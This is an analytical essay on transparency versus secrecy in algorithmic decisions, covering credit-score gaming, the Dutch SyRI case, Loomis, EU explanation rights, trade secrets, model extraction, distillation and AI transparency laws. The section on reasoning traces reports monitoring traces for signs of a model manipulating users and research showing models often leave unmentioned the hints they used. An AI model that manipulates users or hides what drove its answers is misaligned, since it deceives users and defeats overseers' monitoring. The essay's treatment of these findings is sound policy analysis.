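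Releasing tools that criminals can misuse can also be justified. Hall and colleagues note that security researchers have overwhelmingly defended encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, because the functions that criminals exploit also protect dissidents and journalists, and because people have to study such tools to limit the harm. They accept that the case for release depends on the context. Releasing a model's weights similarly lets independent researchers examine it more closely than they usually can through a company's servers. That benefit can outweigh occasional fraud, but release is harder to defend if a single misuse could kill thousands of people.

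Outsiders can sometimes exploit a system that has no fault. *The CoinAlg Bind* (2026) examines trading algorithms that invest on behalf of their users. If the algorithm is public, an outsider can simulate it, predict its next trades and profit at the users' expense. No repair to the code prevents this, because the outsider exploits correct knowledge of what the algorithm will do. Keeping the algorithm private may still let an insider profit in the same way.

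### When does it pay to game a score?

Gaming means changing what a system measures about you without changing what it is meant to measure. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the example of a person who straps a fitness tracker to a dog to earn a better health score. Someone who takes up running to raise the same score is not gaming it, because their health improves too.

Computer scientists study such behaviour as strategic classification, using a model that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. The institution publishes its rule first, and people then decide whether to change their measured features. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) describes each person's payoff as the benefit of acceptance minus the cost of the change. If a loan is worth B to an applicant, each extra point costs c and the applicant is d points short, gaming pays when

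c × d < B.

Suppose the bank publishes its cut-off of 60 points. A loan is worth €160 to each applicant, and a short-term lender charges €30 to make an applicant's debts look €1,000 lower on the day of the application, which adds one point to their score. Five points cost €150 and six cost €180, so only applicants who score 55 to 59 gain by gaming the score. The woman with 53 points would have to spend €210, so she doesn't try.

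Now suppose 100 people have each score from 50 to 69. Those with 60 points repay 80% of the time, and the rate falls by two percentage points for each point below 60. The bank earns €100 from a borrower who repays and loses €400 on one who doesn't, so it breaks even on borrowers with 60 points. The 500 applicants who game the score still repay 74% of the time on average, so the bank loses an average of €30 on each of them, or €15,000 in total.

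The bank could respond by raising the cut-off to 65. Applicants with 55 to 59 points could then no longer afford to reach it, but those with 60 to 64, who deserve a loan, would have to buy points to get one.

| Cut-off | What a bought point changes | Who buys points | What they spend | Bank's result on their loans, compared with no gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Only the score | People with 55–59 | €45,000 | €15,000 worse |
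| 65 | Only the score | People with 60–64 | €45,000 | No change |
| 60 | The score and the chance of repayment | People with 55–59 | €45,000 | No change |

In the second row, the bank's decisions are again perfectly accurate, but at honest borrowers' expense. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which the true standard is 50, the institution demands 52, and qualified people with 50 or 51 have to pay to reach 52.

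The burden is also unequal if some people pay more per point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups with different costs, such as applicants with and without access to test preparation. With the cut-off at 65, someone who can borrow cheaply and pays €15 a point can raise their score from 55 to 65 and get a loan the bank should refuse. A good borrower who starts at 62 but pays €60 a point can afford only two points and is turned away.

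In the last row of the table, the same €30 buys something useful, such as help paying off €1,000 of debt for good. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that people can change their features but that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Under that assumption, a person who moves from 57 to 60 repays as often as someone who had 60 all along. The bank breaks even on the 500 new borrowers, and publishing the cut-off has helped them get loans they can repay. If only half of the improvement is real, they repay 77% of the time and the bank loses €7,500. Publishing the cut-off can therefore help or harm, depending on what people do to raise their scores.

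### What gaming does to other people

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017), gaming is the most prominent of the "perverse effects" of publishing a model. Tax evaders could learn that large donations to charity attract an audit and stop making them. De Laat contrasts data that merely predict an outcome, such as a lender's data on whether someone will repay, with the guest ratings used in hotel rankings, which describe quality itself. Openness about those rankings makes owners clean their rooms more thoroughly.

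That contrast is useful but too sharp. A record of paying bills on time also only predicts repayment, yet a person who starts paying on time may well become a better borrower. De Laat notes that hotels can also buy fake reviews. A better test is whether the easiest way to improve the measure also improves what it is meant to indicate.

The other perverse effect De Laat discusses, taken from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, is stigma. If an airport publishes that its model treats membership of a religious group as a sign of danger, travellers may become more suspicious of everyone in that group. That is a real harm, but keeping the model secret still leaves people in the group facing extra searches and makes it harder for them to challenge the model. De Laat would give the full model only to oversight bodies, though individuals could still get a report on decisions made about them.

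Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral term and judge it by its effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and people's autonomy. Gaming usually makes decisions less accurate. It also tends to favour people with money, education or few scruples. If police rely on a known profile of smugglers' cars, large criminal networks have the most reason to learn the profile and the means to avoid it, so searches fall more heavily on petty criminals and innocent drivers. Gaming also wastes people's time, even when it doesn't change the outcome.

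Gaming can also protect people. In 2016, amid rumours that police were using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock in North Dakota, more than a million users marked themselves as being there. This made the data almost useless for finding the real protesters. *The right to game AI-systems* (van den Boom, 2025) treats gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare.

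Preventing gaming also harms some people. If a lender stopped using debt, which people can disguise, and used postcode instead because it is hard to change, errors would shift onto people in poor districts. Keeping a rule half secret also favours people who know where to look. Bambauer and Zarsky note that advice on manipulating credit scores tends to appear on specialist websites and in the trade press. Publishing the rule would at least give everyone the same information.

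### Is the threat overstated?

Institutions often say that people would game any system they disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that disclosure can cause serious harm in this way only if four conditions hold:

- The system relies on a weak proxy, a measure only loosely connected to what the institution cares about.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
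- Changing it costs less than the better decision is worth.
- The change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it.

The scorecard meets all four. Debt on a single day is a weak sign of a person's finances, and a free loan from a cousin can change it for a week. Instead of hiding the measure, the bank can strengthen it by using average debt over the past year. Borrowing €7,000 for a week would then lower the woman's figure by only about €134, or an eighth of a point. To gain seven points, she would have to keep her debts €7,000 lower all year, and by then her finances might really have improved.

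Institutions can also disclose selectively. The bank could say that its model predicts missed payments within two years, and publish how often the model is right, without revealing how to raise a score. Applicants and journalists could then question whether missed payments are a fair thing to predict. The bank could also list the facts its model uses without giving their weights. Cofone and Strandburg add that models with many features are hard to game because a person has to understand how the features combine and then change several of them at once.

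That last argument is weaker when the bank gives counterfactual explanations. An applicant doesn't have to understand hundreds of decision trees if the bank tells her which two facts to change and by how much. Companies can also work out how to game the algorithm for her. Sax and Wang, in *From threat to opportunity*, describe a business model in which firms promise customers transparency about an algorithm as part of a paid service for gaming it. The four conditions still apply, but a model's complexity alone does little to prevent gaming.

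Bambauer and Zarsky disagree with Cofone and Strandburg partly about what counts as gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky count future home buyers who start using credit cards and paying them off to build a record, because they think this doesn't make the buyers more responsible. Cofone and Strandburg think that a borrower who learns to pay on time and keep debts low has probably become more creditworthy. A lender could settle this for its own customers by checking whether people who changed their habits after a disclosure later repaid as often as others with the same score. Both articles reason from examples and don't measure how much gaming results from disclosure.

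Cofone and Strandburg also warn that institutions have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias, poor design or commercially valuable information. Strandburg told NYU Law that the gaming argument sometimes seemed to be "used as an excuse" to avoid debating these issues. An institution that makes the argument should at least be able to say which fact people would change, how much effort or money that would take, and why the change would be misleading.

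### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government faced such a challenge over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. If someone's combination of indicators scored above a cut-off, an analyst checked the result, and the ministry could send a risk report to the authorities. The report did not prove fraud, but the ministry could keep it for up to two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person.

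Civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI. According to The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the state withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew them. The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts and did not use self-learning methods. The judges could not check this because the state gave them no objectively verifiable information either.

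The state's worry was plausible for some indicators. An earlier Dutch project, begun in 2005, used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Someone who falsely claimed to live alone in an empty flat, and knew about this check, could leave a tap running. That would meet all of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions. For other indicators, disclosure could also encourage compliance. The government gave the example of a claimant with a bank account known to the tax office but not to the municipality. A claimant who learns that the two compare records may declare the account, which is what the state wants, although another may move the money into cash.

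Much of what the state withheld would have been little use to either of them. The state said that inspectors had validated the model, but neither the law nor the evidence in court showed how. It could have published the validation method and the share of risk reports that led to proven fraud without revealing a single indicator. Such figures would also have helped test the claimants' complaint about discrimination. By the time of the hearing, the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased links based on low income or an immigrant background.

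On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, noting undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. But it found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion, and found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It also ruled that the law did too little to limit how much data was used and for what purposes.

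Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that the court "was not persuaded" that the authorities had to hide how the SyRI risk model worked. But the court objected to the lack of insight into the indicators and the model "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to make up for it, so a fraud-detection system could perhaps keep some indicators secret if the law provided other protection. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, and the government did not appeal.

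## How far may commercial secrecy limit disclosure?

A company may want to hide how its model works even if nobody could cheat the model. If the bank published its scorecard, a rival could lend by the same rules the next day without paying for the years of loan records behind them. The Dutch state kept SyRI's indicators secret to catch fraud, but a business usually hides its model to protect an investment, and the law helps it do so.

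### What trade secret law protects

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the European Union's trade secrets directive, which the Court of Justice quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), people who normally deal with such information must also not generally know it or have easy access to it. The bank's points table could qualify if the bank controls who can open the file, but the fact that the bank considers debt could not, because every lender does.

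Trade secret law prohibits theft and breach of confidence. It doesn't stop a rival from working out the same thing independently or, unless a contract forbids it, from testing a product it has lawfully bought. A patent gives stronger protection for about 20 years, since its owner can exclude even people who came up with the invention independently, but the owner has to publish how the invention works.

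Companies often prefer secrecy to patents for protecting models and data. Patent law generally excludes mathematical methods as such, and data, such as a collection of loan records, is not an invention. A model may be obsolete before a patent office has examined it, and its owner can rarely tell whether a rival is using the patented technique on private servers. Secrecy requires no application and does not expire, although a single leak can destroy it.

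The usual argument for protecting commercial secrets is that it rewards investment. Suppose a bank spent €2 million on the records and analysis behind its lending model. If a rival could copy the result for €20,000 and offer cheaper loans, the bank might never have done the work. This is a good reason to protect information that competitors would pay for, but not to hide the fact that a model wrongly refuses women more often than men, because that secret is valuable only as long as customers and regulators don't find out. Companies can also claim more protection than the law would grant them, because nobody examines a trade secret until there is a dispute, whereas a patent office examines every application.

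Secrecy can also hide errors. In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after the risk-assessment program COMPAS rated him a high risk. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his form. But the program's maker kept secret how much weight each answer carried, so he could not show how much the wrong one had raised his score.

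### A prison sentence and a secret score

The leading American case on such scores is *State v. Loomis*. In 2013, Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

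Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this in 2016, reasoning that he had seen the report and could check the answers it relied on, which came from public records and his own statements. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required every report to carry a warning to judges that the maker keeps the weights secret and that some studies have found the scores unfair to minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

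The court's reasoning about accuracy is weak, because a person can confirm that every input is correct and still not know whether the program used the inputs sensibly. The refused borrower knows that she missed one payment, but not whether the bank deducted 15 points for it or 50. The warning has a similar flaw, because a judge who reads it has reason to distrust the score but can't tell from it how far wrong the score might be.

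Another American court took secrecy more seriously. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to go to trial over performance scores that could lead to their dismissal and that a private company had calculated by a secret method. The judge observed that if the policy was unfair, the remedy was to end it, which would leave the company's secret intact. This remedy is attractive when the customer is a public body, because it can buy a different product without forcing the company to reveal its formula.

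American borrowers have a clearer right than Loomis had. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific main reasons, and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances too high for the credit limit, and have done so for decades without publishing their formulas.

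### What European law entitles a person to

In the EU, the main rights come from the GDPR. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble mentions a right to an explanation but is not binding, so lawyers argued for years over whether Article 15 grants that right.

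In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a company that only calculates scores still makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender draws heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, if they significantly affect someone in a way that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank therefore cannot avoid giving an explanation by having an officer approve each refusal. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can make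 exceptions.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. But Article 86 is in another chapter, which the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the classification rules have not taken effect.

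### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice explained how the GDPR right works, and how it fits with trade secrets, in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to say no more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although she had just lost a phone contract because of it. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused on the ground that the agency had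 told her enough, though it had added nothing since the ruling.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what she would need to know. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the agency to disclose.

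In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and why it came out as it did. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

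The agency claimed secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. It can limit the explanation to protect a secret, but the person must still receive some information.

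This judgment removes much of the conflict between explanation and secrecy. A useful letter to the refused borrower doesn't need to contain the scorecard's formula, and the formula alone would not be a lawful answer. The balancing rule is also a real change, because a company can no longer reject a request simply on its own claim of secrecy. Verifying the explanation is a harder problem. CK had good reason to doubt what the agency told her, and she can't test a counterfactual without access to the model. The Court said the agency must explain why its reassuring account didn't match the score that led to the refusal. But if the agency gave another inaccurate account, she might be unable to detect it without help from an authority that had seen the secret.

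### How courts have applied the ruling

German courts have disagreed about how much detail people can demand about their credit scores. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that a credit agency must explain which data affect a score, in what way and with what weight, and that trade secrecy is no defence. Other trial courts in Bavaria have let agencies keep the weights secret.

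In a case against the Hessian data protection authority, an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in late 2025 that the credit agency SCHUFA must explain a woman's credit score but may keep some details secret. She had no record of missed payments when she applied for a €5,000 loan, but SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA must tell her which data it used and why they predict repayment, rank the data by influence, and explain how changes would alter the score, but it may withhold its formula and comparison groups. The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that the court found abstract or general information insufficient, and that the authority must intervene but may choose how.

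SCHUFA had argued that it would lose an advantage built on decades of analysis if it disclosed the weights. But in April 2025 it announced a new score with twelve published criteria, from which consumers could add up their own points. After that, the judges saw no plausible reason to refuse the woman an explanation. SCHUFA may also have less to lose than it claimed, because a rival that copied a points table would still lack the records on 67.9 million people that SCHUFA uses to fill it in and keep it up to date.

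Austria's highest administrative court has also narrowed the right to an explanation. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had established that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments, but not that the company had refused him anything. The judges held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation only if an actual decision affected the person. Someone who merely suspects that a score is hurting him must therefore identify a refusal before he can claim an explanation.

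On the same day, the court ruled in another case that general economic statistics do not become a person's data just because an agency uses them to calculate that person's score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* explains that the judges left open whether an agency might have to disclose such figures when it explains an automated decision. The law may also change. The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a later draft from the member states dropped the idea.

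### Laws on training data

The disputes over credit scores concern one person's result, but newer laws require developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to tell the public what data they trained it on. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune somebody else's model. They expect that plaintiffs or officials might enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

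The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the data used to train general-purpose models. The Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, requires developers to name large public datasets and list the internet domains from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10%. It requires much less detail about privately licensed data, which is one of the ways it accommodates trade secrets.

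The published summaries have given little detail so far. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Orr describes OpenAI's California disclosure, in which the company says it uses publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. An author could not learn from this whether OpenAI had used her novel, or a patient whether it had used a leaked medical file.

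xAI challenged the Californian law in court, arguing that it violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by forcing companies to give up trade secrets, and the First Amendment by forcing them to speak against their will. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company has appealed. The property argument has some basis. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property that the government may not take without compensation, but it found no taking where a company had handed over data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A summary at OpenAI's level of detail also reveals little that a competitor could use, so the argument would be much stronger against a law that demanded exact sources and proportions.

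Orr's main criticism is that even a complete list of contents would not explain why they were included. The large developers run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find pages or which ones they collect first. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look planned, so readers can't see that the developers could have decided differently.

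This is a fair account of what the summaries omit, but satisfying it would mean disclosing the information that developers have the best claim to keep secret. A company's methods for filtering its data and the proportions in which it mixes them are expensive to develop, and a rival could apply them immediately. Telling an author whether their book was used would be far less useful to a rival and far more useful to the author. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to stay vague. That reason is understandable, but it is unrelated to rewarding investment, and trade secret law is a poor justification for hiding evidence of possible infringement.

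### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can sometimes reconstruct a model from its outputs, without access to the company's files. Suppose the bank puts its scorecard behind a website that returns only "yes" or "no", and a rival guesses that the bank adds up points. The rival first enters an applicant with no debts, no missed payments and no time in the job, and looks for the lowest income that gets a loan. By halving the range each time, it needs seven attempts to find the right figure, €20,000, among 128 possible ones from €0 to €127,000. It then repeats the search three times, changing one fact each time.

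| Applicant | Lowest income that gets a loan | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| No job history, debt or missed payment | €20,000 | The starting point |
| One year in the job | €15,000 | A year is worth €5,000 of income |
| Debt of €1,000 | €21,000 | €1,000 of debt cancels €1,000 of income |
| One missed payment | €35,000 | A missed payment costs €15,000 of income |

After 28 attempts the rival can reproduce every decision the bank makes. If the website also explains refusals, for example with "with an income of €20,000 you would have got the loan", the rival needs only four attempts. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that the same kind of reasoning works against real commercial services. When a service reported exact probabilities from a logistic regression, they could solve for all the model's weights with about as many queries as there were weights.

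The risk of copying comes from many answers taken together, however, and one person's explanation reveals very little. A bank can protect itself by checking applicants' identity and limiting how often anyone can ask. A model built from hundreds of decision trees also takes many more queries to imitate than a scorecard with four facts. The risk of copying is therefore a good argument against an unlimited, anonymous explanation service, but a weak one against giving CK an explanation.

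Language models are more exposed, because companies sell their answers in large numbers. A rival can collect these answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca, which followed instructions in a similar style. The project cost less than $600. Trade secret law gives limited help here, since an answer that any customer can buy is hardly secret. Developers instead rely on terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models, and on technical measures to detect those who do.

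### Why developers hide raw reasoning

The reasoning that many chatbots write out before they answer, called a reasoning trace, is especially useful for distillation because it contains the method as well as the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek published evidence of this in January 2025 with its model R1. It trained one copy of a smaller model by trial and error and another on examples that R1 had produced, including the traces. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first copy got 47.0% right and the second 72.6%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the final answers, but it shows how much a weaker model can gain from training on a stronger one's output.

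When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary in place of the raw trace. It gave three reasons:

- *Competitive advantage.* The company did not elaborate, but the experiment with R1 shows what a rival could gain.
- *Monitoring.* OpenAI wanted to be able to read the trace for signs that the model was manipulating users. For that, the model has to be free to write what it likes there, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep the trace polite, or to show users text without such training.
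- *User experience.* A raw trace can be long and confusing.

Anthropic at first showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but warned that this might help people get around the model's safeguards. Starting with Claude 4 in May 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise long reasoning, and offered full access to developers who arranged it with the company. Google also moved to summaries that spring. Anyone who runs a model with published weights, however, can read everything it writes.

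The evidence from R1 makes the competitive reason for hiding the reasoning trace convincing. The monitoring reason supports leaving the trace untrained more directly than it supports hiding it, although a company that published every trace would probably feel pressure to tidy them up. The user experience reason is the weakest, since a developer could show the trace only when a user clicks a button.

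Users lose less than it may seem when they see a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace, because even the raw trace can mislead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. But a summary adds another layer that users can't check, and it hides the trace from outside researchers who might discover such problems.

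### How much the large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the third edition of an annual index that is the most systematic measure of what AI companies disclose. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, on 100 indicators covering the data, the model and its use. Companies can report on themselves. For the six that did not, the researchers gathered public information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

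The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100 for 13 companies, 17 points lower than in 2024 and four points higher than in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies were also generally secretive about how they acquired their training data and what it contained.

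The fall in scores since 2024 overstates how much companies have changed, because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. But participation also fell, and that doesn't depend on the scoring. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The total score also doesn't show who gets the information, and the index goes out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 among the models assessed, and newer models have since replaced them.

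IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is less clear that OpenAI or Google could do so without losing more than IBM did. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which want to know what they are buying, and such firms were considerably more open in the index than those that sell to consumers. IBM's models are also not among the most capable, so a rival would gain less from its methods. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. The five companies that published theirs scored higher on average, but DeepSeek got only 32 points and Alibaba 26.

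Companies disclose some information to regulators or chosen partners but not to the public. The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on this private disclosure.

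## Can disclosure to selected people settle these conflicts?

A bank can tell an applicant why it refused them, show an auditor its whole model, and disclose nothing to its rivals. The stakeholder groups in the IEEE standard suggest this solution, because different groups need different information and not all of them need the most sensitive details. If the full details go only to people who can use them for everyone's benefit, the conflict between openness and secrecy may disappear.

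The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the term "qualified transparency" for disclosure limited to selected recipients, such as a regulator or auditor, who must keep the information confidential. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), he distinguishes how much a company reveals, to whom, and how soon. For example, a search company could show its ranking rules to a few experts now and publish them in ten years, when they are useless to spammers.

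De Laat's proposal to show the full model only to oversight bodies rests on the same idea, and on the point that most other readers could not follow a complex model anyway. Auditors are not applying for a loan or running a rival bank, so showing them the model carries much less risk of gaming or copying.

Limiting disclosure to selected people reduces the harm to privacy but does not eliminate it, because an auditor who reads patients' records is still another stranger who has seen them. Each recipient can also leak what they receive. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five recipients and 18% with twenty (1 − 0.99^20).

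Disclosure to selected people also works only when they can use the information for its intended purpose. An auditor can test whether the bank refuses women more often than men. But if the bank refuses a borrower because it wrongly recorded a payment as missed, only she knows that she made the payment, so she still needs to be told the reasons herself.

### Who sees, who publishes and who can refuse

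Three laws apply the idea in different ways.

| Law | Who sees the detail | Who publishes | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities and the European Commission | The authorities, without confidential information | Source code of high-risk systems, until other checks prove insufficient |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a national authority has vetted | The researchers, who must make their results free to read | Nothing on its own decision, but it can ask the authority to change a request |
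| California's SB 53 | The company's own staff, with some reports to a state office | The company | Whatever it can justify redacting on listed grounds |

Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. They can demand its source code only if documents and tests have proved insufficient and they need the code to judge whether the system complies. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request documents, run its own evaluation and appoint outside experts to help. Everyone involved must protect trade secrets. Because most high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, national authorities have little to inspect yet, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models will be tested first.

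The Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher might ask a video platform for data on whether its recommendations steer teenagers towards extreme diets. The researcher has to be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be safe. If the platform objects that the request would endanger security or trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide the data, and the authority decides. This arrangement turns private evidence into public knowledge better than the other two, because researchers who get access must publish their results. It still depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted data that was already public.

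SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, they may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

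Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office also receives large developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

However, no outsider routinely reads the unredacted frameworks, so SB 53 is a weak form of qualified transparency. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The duty to keep the full text helps only an investigator who already has a reason to look.

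The law's defenders describe it as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. AI changes so quickly that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims.

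Ten months after SB 53 took effect, the checking was the less developed part. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Their study is a guide to carrying out the law and doesn't measure whether the law has made anyone safer.

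They report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. It also creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This office may matter more than the shorter deadline, because California sends its reports to an office that mainly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes.

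### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 some AI companies began to let outsiders work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions.

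The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six of its employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions. METR is allowed to say that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. The second right is valuable because it can show readers whether a redaction is important.

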